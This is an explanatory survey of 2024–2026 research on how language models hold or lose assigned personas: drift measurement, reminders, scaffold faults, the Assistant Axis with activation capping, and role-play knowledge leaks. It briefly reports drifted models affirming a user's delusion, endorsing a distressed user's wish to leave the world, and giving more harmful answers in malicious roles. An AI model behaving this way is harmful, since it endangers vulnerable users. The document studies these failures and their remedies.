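Kim and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One feature was active for words such as "Oh!" when a speaker in a conversation expressed surprise or realisation. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

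Positive steering doubled accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while steering the other way lowered it to 23.8%. Positive steering also increased the frequency of all four conversational behaviours, of checking results, and of going back to try another route.

This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but not that the model reasons by simulating several people. A feature for "Oh!" could improve arithmetic because sudden doubt makes the model check its work, which a single character could also do. The controls support this explanation. Randomly chosen conversational features beat random features unrelated to conversation by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the gain came from something specific to surprise.

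Training experiments gave similar results. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter base model almost entirely for correct Countdown answers, its output began to include self-directed questions and contradictions of earlier statements, although the reward did not require this. Models first trained on dialogues between several characters then learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. In one case, accuracy after 150 steps was 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. But dialogues naturally include objections and corrections, while the monologues went more or less straight to the answer, so monologues with as many false starts would be a fairer comparison.

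#### Whether the voices are personas

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the texts are conversations among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a conversation. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for the voices in the activations of four models as the models answered difficult multiple-choice questions. They defined eight personas by their roles in problem-solving, including an Interpreter who restates the problem, an Explorer who tries alternatives, a Verifier who checks results and an Arbiter who commits to an answer.

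They found a direction v for each persona by contrasting a prompt such as "Respond like a strategic planner" with one that forbade the behaviour, and measured the activations a along it at every step t:

s(t) = (v · a(t)) / |v|

The paper calls the eight resulting curves a "polylogue". The Interpreter was strongest at the beginning and the Arbiter at the end, as one would expect from the order of work on any problem.

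Herrmann and colleagues then tested whether the directions represented the personas they were named after. The curves predicted with 61% to 81% accuracy, depending on the model, whether an answer would be correct, but eight random directions did about as well. The persona with the strongest activity often differed from the one a judge model identified in the text. In two of the four models, a fixed ranking of the personas by how common they were matched the judge's labels better than the activations did. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to two to four independent ones.

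Steering produced small gains in three models, the largest from 44.4% to 48.8%, and a large loss in the fourth, from 53.0% to 38.5%. With 504 questions per model and no significance tests, the smaller gains could be due to chance. Herrmann and colleagues say that their terms describe patterns of activation and do not imply separate agents or voices in the model.

Their eight personas are also much less developed than Vos. The Verifier has no history or opinions and appears whenever the model checks something, so "verifying" describes it just as well. The voices that Kim and colleagues describe seem richer, but a judge instructed to look for personalities supplied them. "Persona" would be more than the analysts' label if a voice kept traits that its current task did not require. For example, if the checker who objected to "deep-seated" also preferred short words every time it appeared, and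 the other voices did not, we could predict its word choice from a description of the character but not from a description of the reasoning step.

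## Measurements of consistency over long conversations

After an hour, Hanneke Vos's conversation with a patient may be many times longer than the biography in her prompt. By then the assigned persona may have faded, with her plain talk replaced by the polite, tidy manner of the default Assistant. A model without an assigned persona can also drift from its usual character, as when a helpful assistant starts to present itself as a lonely user's only friend. An agent can also contradict itself without drifting. Vos might say in an interview that she never lets a patient wait, and then let one wait nineteen days. Each of these failures needs its own measurement, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

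### Questions to a copy of the conversation

Asking a character about itself in the middle of a conversation would change the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating dialogues between personas, avoid this by questioning a copy:

1. Before the conversation begins, the program gives the model its persona and asks three fixed questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. The program stores the answers.
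2. Before a later turn, it sends the same persona and the conversation so far to a separate copy of the model and asks the questions again.
3. It stores the new answers and discards the copy, so the questions never enter the real conversation.
4. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
5. The program compares the vector of the first answer, e₀, with that of the answer at turn t, eₜ:

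drift = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.13 if they are 30 degrees apart, and 1 if they are at right angles. The copy always picks the most probable next token, so chance should have little effect on the differences.

This distance measures change, which can differ from error. If the model misreads the biography and plays a television doctor throughout, the drift stays near zero. If a patient dies and Vos then gives a different answer about what motivates her, the drift rises even though her behavior is believable. The method also assumes that a paraphrase barely moves the vector. Where that assumption fails, a change of tone looks like a change of values, while adding a "not" may barely affect the score. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, so Vos can get the same score whether she starts to sound more like the Assistant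 or more like her patient.

Direct questions may also prompt a model to return to its role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' answers about their personas stayed stable while their behaviour in free conversation drifted.

Luo and Laban separately counted "echoing", a kind of drift in which an agent takes over its partner's role, as when a client who came for advice starts giving it. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of ordinary conversations, depending on which models were talking. A likely cause is the format of the transcript. Chat models learn to treat text marked "assistant" as their own and text marked "user" as someone else's, and when two models share one transcript, the labels can be wrong for one of them. Luo and Laban's program therefore records who said what and relabels the whole history as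 "self" and "partner" for whichever agent speaks next.

With this change, the annotators found no echoing, although a model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations. Drift in the answers fell much less, by 0.006 to 0.042, and the smallest reduction could be due to chance. Since only the labels had changed, much of the echoing probably came from a fault in the program rather than a weakness of the personas.

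### Attention decay and reminders

In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself. They suggested attention decay as the cause. To compute the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the persona's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 400-token persona would get half of it after 400 tokens of conversation and 5% after 7,600. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

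The other speaker also affects consistency. Partisans in simulated debates shift their positions, and Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that some models move their partners towards their own style while others easily adopt their partner's.

If a persona influences a model less as the text gets longer, repeating the persona should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. After every four messages, four judge models that had not seen the persona rated the latest part of the conversation on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. The researchers did not question the student about the persona.

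They compared three kinds of correction. A reminder was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona. Reinjection repeated the full persona prompt. For a specific instruction, another model compared each symptom's current rating with its rating at the first check, then wrote two to four sentences about what the student should show more or less of. The program inserted the correction before the student's next reply and then removed it. Corrections came either on a fixed schedule (after the second, fourth and sixth checks) or whenever the score was at least about 4.3 points from its starting value.

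| Correction | Timing | Average score, first → last check | Reduction in the rate of decline after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | When the score moved | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Reinjection | Fixed | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Reinjection | When the score moved | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When the score moved | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

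The corrections all slowed the decline but did not stop it. The last column covers only the period when corrections could have an effect. Without correction, the score fell by about 20 points, including roughly 8 by the second check. With specific instructions, it fell by 7.7 points, about 61% less, and most of that loss came before the first instruction could take effect. Correcting the student from the first few replies might therefore have preserved more of the persona.

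Correcting only after signs of drift had no consistent advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule. It triggered four or five reminders or reinjections in a typical conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Reinjection did modestly better than the short reminder overall, but the difference was not statistically significant within either severity of ADHD. The effects of both wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between checks when there was no correction and stayed roughly level when there was one.

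The 87% is probably too high an estimate of how well specific instructions preserve a character. The model that wrote the instructions worked from the same 18 ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure success, so it could tell the student to display what the judges were counting. A test with a different questionnaire, or with readers who know the persona, would show whether the instructions also preserved the rest of the character. The study had no human conversations for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the decline was an error. A real student might mention fewer symptoms as the conversation moved on.

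### An agent that forgot its name

A persona can also disappear all at once. In February 2026, an agent called Paul was running continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talking to its user through the chat service Discord. After a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that wake an agent so that it can check for work, it answered a greeting as if it were meant for somebody else. It referred to Paul in the third person and said it had no direct access to Discord. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had weakened the persona. He replayed the incident and similar conversations with the persona in the system prompt throughout, and the agent did not lose the persona in any of 46 tests.

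The cause was in the scaffold, which sent the persona when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. In a recorded test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The conversation history stayed complete, so the model could still read everything Paul had said, but it no longer had the instruction to be Paul.

Fraile Navarro then varied the persona and the number of heartbeats separately. When the persona was missing from resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, and all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed. When the persona was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeat with a human conversation containing many details about Paul, the agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system prompt. Conversation history can therefore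 sustain a persona for at least one more turn, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of a heartbeat's lack of personal detail. Restoring the persona brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

A user might not notice the change. When the greeting did not mention Paul, the agent without its persona chatted normally in all ten sessions and called itself Claude when asked who it was. Some sessions seemed to recover after the user objected, but only 1 of 18 such agents then identified as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose persona had been present throughout. Fraile Navarro revised the categories used for those counts after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, which hardly changes the conclusion.

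The ADHD experiment calls for testing in free conversation, because direct questions can miss that a student's symptoms have faded there. This experiment calls for direct questions, because ordinary conversation did not reveal that the agent had stopped being Paul. The results come from one model and one program. Users of the agent software OpenClaw later reported the same fault, and its developers applied a simple remedy by making the program send the persona on every turn. If Vos's scaffold runs the model overnight to check for test results, it should do the same, or the model may reply to the patient as Claude in the morning.

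### The Assistant Axis

Paul reverted to the default character of the underlying model, which can itself be unstable. Lu and colleagues studied this in January 2026 with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. From the answers in 275 roles, they derived a direction in each model's activations that measures how close the model is to its default character:

1. From the 1,200 answers for each role, they kept those in which a judge model found the role expressed.
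2. They averaged the activations over all tokens of these answers, which gave a vector for the role.
3. They asked the same questions without a persona, or with a neutral instruction such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged those activations in the same way.
4. They subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the default vector:

v = a(default) − mean of a(role)

The direction v is called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on this axis is the projection of its activations onto v, and a high value means the model is close to its default character.

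The subtraction would produce some direction in any model, so Lu and colleagues compared v with the main dimension along which the roles differed. The two pointed in largely the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the opposite end.

Steering Qwen along the axis changed its behaviour. When given the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering made it speak like a mystic and claim to pray to "the god of the code". A designer who wants a model to play Vos fully would thus need to move it some distance from the Assistant, but moving it too far could make her plain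 speech mystical.

#### Conversations that move the Assistant

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. All three models stayed near the Assistant's end when helping with code and writing, but moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The messages with the strongest effect disclosed emotional distress, pressed the models to reflect on themselves, asked what they experience, or requested writing in a particular voice. Checklists, technical questions and requests for edits kept them close to their default character.

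Attention decay is a poor explanation for these movements, because the models had no system prompt to attend to. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position changed from one reply to the next. The models seem to respond mainly to what the user has just written, although the user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation. In one case Qwen, playing a broker of inside information, moved back towards the Assistant after several requests for explanations, and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

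A model's distance from the Assistant only partly predicts how often it gives harmful answers. When the first turn put a model in a role and the second contained a harmful request, its distance from the Assistant after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

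Drift in longer conversations could harm a user. Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening its consciousness, and told them they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

#### Holding activity in range

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the model's position along the axis. If h stands for the activations at one layer and v is scaled to length 1, the program replaces h with

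h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

As an invented example, let the minimum be 10. If the position is 12, the formula's min term is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the program adds 3 units of v, which raises the position to exactly 10 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Applying this at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama) cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's announcement of it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not get worse. In replays of the conversations above, the capped models also questioned the delusion and suggested that the distressed user talk to other people.

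Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the effect may be smaller on new ones. The chosen minimum was close to the default Assistant's average position, so capping probably also adjusts many ordinary replies, although Anthropic calls it a light-touch intervention that acts only when activity leaves its normal range. The three models are also much less capable than the best current models, and they either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off.

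Vos's persona fades when the model returns to the Assistant. Capping pushes the model in that direction, so it would be a poor way to maintain her persona. Qwen still accepted roles with the cap in place, but Lu and colleagues did not measure how well it played them.

### Long coding sessions

The Assistant stayed stable over 15 turns of coding, but agents now work on code for thousands of steps. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their longest analysis, first published in May, used one session with 9,643 agent steps. They copied the context at 12 points and had 23 models continue from the copies. As in SPASM, they put questions only to the copies, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after the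 coding session.

A judge model rated how far each answer kept to the Assistant's usual manner, from 0 to 3. To separate the effect of a coding session from the effect of a long prompt, Ding and colleagues also tested each model after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift gap = score after filler − score after the session

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the company that made a model nor its reasoning training predicted the size of the gap. Drift was usually present at the earliest measurement and did not build up steadily.

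A coding agent regularly runs out of context space and replaces older parts of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction shortens the context, but it did little to restore the Assistant. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which fell within the range that Ding and colleagues had defined in advance as no meaningful change.

Inserting a short exchange of roughly 78 tokens once before the question worked much better. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrates a one-line answer. It brought nearly all the models close to the top score. However, the reminder nearly gives away the answer to a question about preferences. In tests of other strict formats, where it could not give away the answer, it helped no more than a similar exchange that did not mention the persona. Ding and colleagues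 conclude that the exchange works as a general reset of how the model responds.

The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges disagreed even on whether the gap was positive, and the combined scores of two of them showed no clear drift. The ranking of models varied less between judges. Measurements without a judge also showed a change. Several models wrote much longer answers after the session, and some Claude models broke a rule to output only a single command. An extension in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

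These shifts are also milder than what happened to Paul. The models still correctly identified themselves as AI assistants, and mainly became more willing to express preferences. Unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect, so the content of the history mattered little. All 23 models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the change may be imitation of Claude's style. A model that names a favourite language probably still serves a user who wants working code, but a program that expects one bare command may stop working if the reply contains anything else.

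### Remedies that need access to the model

Anyone who controls the scaffold can relabel the history, repeat the persona, write specific instructions or insert a short exchange, even with a commercial model, because these methods all work through the prompt. Activation capping needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give customers. The same is true of a method Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, which guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention however long the conversation becomes.

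Other remedies change the model's weights. Leins and colleagues report that Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reduced inconsistency by over 55% by training models with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, using measures of persona consistency as the reward. This figure and the 87% for specific instructions come from different tasks and measures, so they do not show which approach works better. Unlike a reminder, training may also teach the model to give stable answers to questions about the persona without behaving any more like the character, if the reward counts those answers.

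### Stated attitudes and later conduct

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between agents' survey answers and their behaviour in conversation. The researchers gave each agent an age, gender, region and education, then surveyed it alone about a topic such as taxes, remote work or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. The survey measured the agent's preference from 1 to 5 and its openness to changing its mind. Two agents then discussed the topic, and a judge model rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The study checked whether nine open-weight models, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, met six expectations derived from research on human attitudes.

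| Expectation | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Agents with closer preferences agree more | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | 7 of 9 |
| An instruction to take a firm stance brings like-minded agents together and drives opposed agents apart | 1 of 9 |
| Two agents who dislike something agree as much as two who like it | 0 of 9 |
| Agents with the same preference agree equally on every topic | 0 of 9 |
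| Opposed agents who are least open agree least | 1 of 9 |

Most models passed the two simple tests and failed the others. In Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with the same preference to 1.90 between agents with opposite ones, as one would expect of people. But agreement reached 4.8 between two agents who both strongly liked something, and only 2.6 between two who both strongly disliked it. Telling opposed agents to take a firm stance raised their agreement by 0.20. This increase resembles the excessive politeness in Smallville, and suggests that the Assistant's habit of agreeing can override both the survey answer and the instruction.

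Errors by the judge may explain part of the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes. When two agents both reject a tax, a judge could easily confuse their opposition to the tax with disagreement between them. The expectations also come from theories of human behaviour, and no people took part in the same discussions. Some of these theories are much less certain than the table suggests, since two people who share a view on taxes may well argue more than two who prefer the same drink.

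All of this can happen in a short conversation. Each agent had its persona in the prompt and had stated its attitude shortly before the discussion, so the persona's influence fading over time is an unlikely cause, and repeating the persona might change little. The nine models are much smaller than those in the ADHD experiment, and larger models may do better.

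## Experiments on personas that know less than the model

Hanneke Vos and the model that plays her both have a lot of cardiology knowledge, so a good diagnosis fits the character as well as the model's ordinary behaviour. The two are easier to tell apart when the persona knows less than the model. If Vos were a first-year medical student and still read every heart tracing correctly, the extra skill would have to come from the underlying model.

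### Weak students in mathematics

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, had seven models solve 100 problems from GSM8K as a middle school student who was either good or bad at mathematics. They described the weak student as anxious, lacking confidence, careless in arithmetic and poor at mental calculation, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. In the paper's example, a father is five times as old as his nine-year-old daughter, and the weak student adds up the nines, hesitates and answers 44.

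In another condition, the model reread its answer as the weak student, judged whether it suited the persona, and revised it. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
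| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

With the strong-student persona, every model's accuracy stayed within three points of its accuracy without a persona. The weak-student persona lowered accuracy by 12 to 29 points in four models and by less than five points in the other three. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that most models lost less than 5%.

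OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, lost no accuracy when it played the weak student, though the persona did change how it sounded. A judge model compared each model's answers as the two students and rated the contrast in reasoning and behaviour from 1 to 3, and o1 averaged 2.7. As the weak student, o1 often made a mistake, noticed it and corrected it before giving the final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suspect that it did this because it was trained to check its own work.

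Revision had a large effect on two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 27.0%, which may be too low for a student described only as below average. The experiment did not compare the models with real students, because it tested whether models follow the instruction, not whether their errors are realistic. Adding a second attribute to the persona often weakened the effect. When the prompt also specified the student's race, Claude's accuracy as the weak student rose from 74.0% to between 88% and 90% for each of the three races tested.

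### Simulated fifth-grade readers

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with real children. Their data contain almost 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to questions about short texts. Each model received a text and one question, and was told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly".

The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 playing a pupil answered 97.4% correctly, and the other five models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Balog and Bakken also tested two models with the whole prompt in Norwegian, which hardly changed their results.

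Their remedy draws on research that links children's reading comprehension to their limited working memory. It changes the scaffold:

1. The model reads the text as a fifth-grader and writes down at most four facts from it.
2. The program removes the text from the prompt.
3. The model answers each question from the facts on its list.

In a variant that imitates scanning a text for an answer, the model sees the question first and writes down at most two relevant facts. Balog and Bakken also tried two simpler methods. One prompted the model to act as a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. The other replaced prompting with a program that changed a random share of the ordinary persona's correct answers (about 29% for Llama) to wrong ones, so that the average score matched the pupils'.

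The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B and, after the slash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The middle column compares the distribution of scores among real pupils with that among simulated pupils, and 0 means that the two are identical. The last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for real pupils and how hard it was for simulated ones.

| Method | Gap in average accuracy (points) | Difference in spread of scores | Correlation of difficulty |
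|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 27.9 / 28.5 | 0.679 / 0.713 | 0.241 / 0.290 |
| Persona who gets two thirds right | 27.7 / 7.3 | 0.661 / 0.106 | 0.220 / 0.340 |
| Random errors added afterwards | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.102 / 0.093 | 0.216 / 0.266 |
| Four facts from the text | 3.7 / 3.1 | 0.093 / 0.086 | 0.301 / 0.304 |
| Two facts for each question | 23.8 / 23.8 | 0.475 / 0.470 | 0.455 / 0.454 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
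| A second group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |

The four-fact method closed most of the gap in these two models and more than half of it in GPT-5.4, where it fell from 28.7 points to 12.9. But random errors reproduced the average and the spread about as well as the method did, so matching those two measures is weak evidence that the simulation resembles a child. Matching the difficulty of individual questions is a better test, and the four-fact method did worse on it than random guessing.

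Guessing does fairly well on this measure because of the question types. A guesser is right half the time on true-or-false questions and much less often on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest. A simulator that understood children's reading should beat guessing easily, but only the two-fact method did better, by a small margin, and it still answered far too many questions correctly.

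Results were also about as good when the program kept four facts at random from a list of twelve as when the model chose the four most important. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their method limits how much the simulated pupil remembers but does not reproduce how a child selects or misremembers facts. The method makes the model miss questions by removing the information it needs, so the model does not have to hold back an answer it has.

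### Facts the character has no access to

Sometimes the character should know less about a scene than the model does. Games and simulations often give the model a record of everything that happens, with notes about who can hear or understand what. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether characters stay within these limits. The title comes from psychologists' term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less.

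In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said, and the character mentions a mirror and the warehouse. This could be a lucky guess, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin in which only the object and the place differ. The measure of leakage is

net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own fact − share that mention the twin's fact

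For example, if 80% of replies mentioned the right object or place and 5% mentioned the twin's, net use would be 75 points. Pure guessing would give about 0.

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. Misunderstanding the rules explains only a small part of this. When Zhang asked the models directly whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes. In scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. Two models often misread the note about hearing, which explains some of their leaks of unheard speech.

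The leaks affected actions as well as dialogue. When four of the models had to choose where a character should search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

#### Writing as the author

Zhang also had the models write the same line while acting as the scene's author instead of the character. On the question of what was said, net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. Zhang suggests that models continue the scene as an all-knowing author would, since fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what a character failed to notice. This fits the simulator account, in which the network extends a text and has no viewpoint inside it. But similar rates don't prove a common cause, and a human author would presumably have kept the information out of the character's line.

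Five of the six commercial models leaked by at most 9 points in the main tests. In about 99% of replies, all six used information that the character was allowed to have, so they were not just staying silent. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked foreign speech by 26 points at low reasoning effort and 3 points at high effort. Reasoning helped few of the open-weight models.

Good behaviour could depend on small details of the prompt. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene record changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 when Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, layout and question together.

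#### Filtering the input

The most reliable remedy was to have the program filter the record before passing it to the model. The program replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as somebody putting something away. Filtering reduced average net use across four kinds of hidden information from 61 points to zero and left the use of permitted information unchanged. Deleting the event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the event's visible part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% after filtering.

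Having the model do the filtering was less reliable. Prompting it to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list reduced leaks by 65% on average, but some models included the hidden fact in the list.

Smallville used a filter of this kind, giving each character its own memory stream of events it had witnessed. If Vos and her patient shared one memory stream, and it included the fact that he secretly still smokes, she might mention it before he had told her. The program would need to keep that fact out of her prompt until he did, which requires an accurate record of who knows what.

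### Beliefs from another century

Filtering can't help when the knowledge a character should lack is in the model's weights. A model playing Charles Darwin has to talk as if light travelled through the ether, although it learned in training that this is false. If the network still encodes the correct answer while the character gives another, the model might revert to the correct one when challenged.

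In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this question with 15 historical personas. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that people of the period believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They created the personas in several ways. The simplest was a system prompt. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. A more extensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains the model on the character's reflections about itself.

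The prompted characters were fluent and passed every test of their name, birthplace, era and occupation. To test how committed the characters were to beliefs from their era, the researchers wrote such a belief as the character's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows scores from an activation probe for truth, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

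| Training | Period beliefs defended | Later answers consistent with the belief | Movement towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |

When challenged on statements that were believed in their period and are still true, the fine-tuned characters defended them 65% of the time, so they were not simply giving in to any challenge. When they withdrew a period belief, they often stayed in character, like a Darwin who politely concedes the point about the ether. The persona also had some influence, since the characters rarely (0.5% of the time) defended false statements that they should have rejected. The model's modern knowledge seems to have limited which beliefs the character would defend, but the model still played the character.

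Open Character Training increased this considerably. Part of the increase may reflect general stubbornness, because these characters also defended 13.5% of the false statements they should have rejected. But they denied modern facts unknown to their period 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, so the training affected more than their willingness to argue.

The probe results need more caution, because a truth probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or how often people write it, rather than to whether it is true. In Llama, a probe trained on plain statements worked on chat-formatted text only at the deeper layers. Sturgeon and colleagues found some agreement between their methods. Statements with a probe score one standard deviation above the average had a 27% chance of being defended, compared with 7% for those one standard deviation below. The relationship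 was weak (a correlation of 0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

The same study included models made broadly misaligned by training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. The Llama version defended false statements 56% of the time, slightly less often than with Open Character Training, although the probe moved by 0.28 on statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The figures aren't directly comparable because the statements differed, but they suggest that two models can defend false statements about equally often while differing in how they represent them.

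A model prompted to play Vos in 1950 might prescribe weeks of bed rest after a heart attack, then abandon the advice as soon as her patient expressed doubt.

### Decisions with the persona removed

There is no correct level of boldness or caution to compare a character with, so in *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared each character's decisions with those of the same model without the persona. They stopped 20 short stories and 20 drama scripts 50% to 70% of the way through and had a model play the main characters from there. The personas covered personality, speech, relationships, private knowledge, goals and the plot so far.

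At every decision with consequences, the program ran the model again with only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model placed the actions from both runs on a five-step scale of force: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line, for instance by theft or threats. The judge also read the persona without seeing the action and named the one or two steps that would suit the character.

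In about three quarters of 2,824 decisions, the action the model chose without the persona already suited the character. Adding the persona changed the action to a different one that suited the character in 16% to 18% of decisions for five of the models and in 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The characters' average scores in interviews during the story were between 87 and 96 out of 100, so they had not forgotten who they were. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview, but when a decision called for force, she chose a more cautious course, as did the model without her persona.

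The figure of three quarters probably overstates what the model would do by itself. The program removed the persona for one decision at a time, so the text still contained everything the character had done before. In an earlier experiment, conversation history alone kept the agent Paul in character, and it may have done the same here. The scale is also coarse. The personas called for "press" in over half of the decisions, so many different actions counted as the same.

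#### Whether the model limits how far a character goes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sets a ceiling on a character's behaviour, but the pattern in their results looks more like movement towards the middle of the scale. When the persona called for crossing a line, the top step of the scale, 20% of the actions fell short, but actions at that step can only deviate downwards. When the persona called for yielding, the bottom step, a third of the actions were more forceful than the persona called for. Over the whole scale, the published shares imply that about 10% of actions were stronger than the persona called for and 7% were weaker.

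The actions the model chose without a persona are better evidence of caution. They were too weak for the character in one decision out of six and too strong in one out of ten. But when the persona called for crossing a line, the model without it still did so in 66% of cases.

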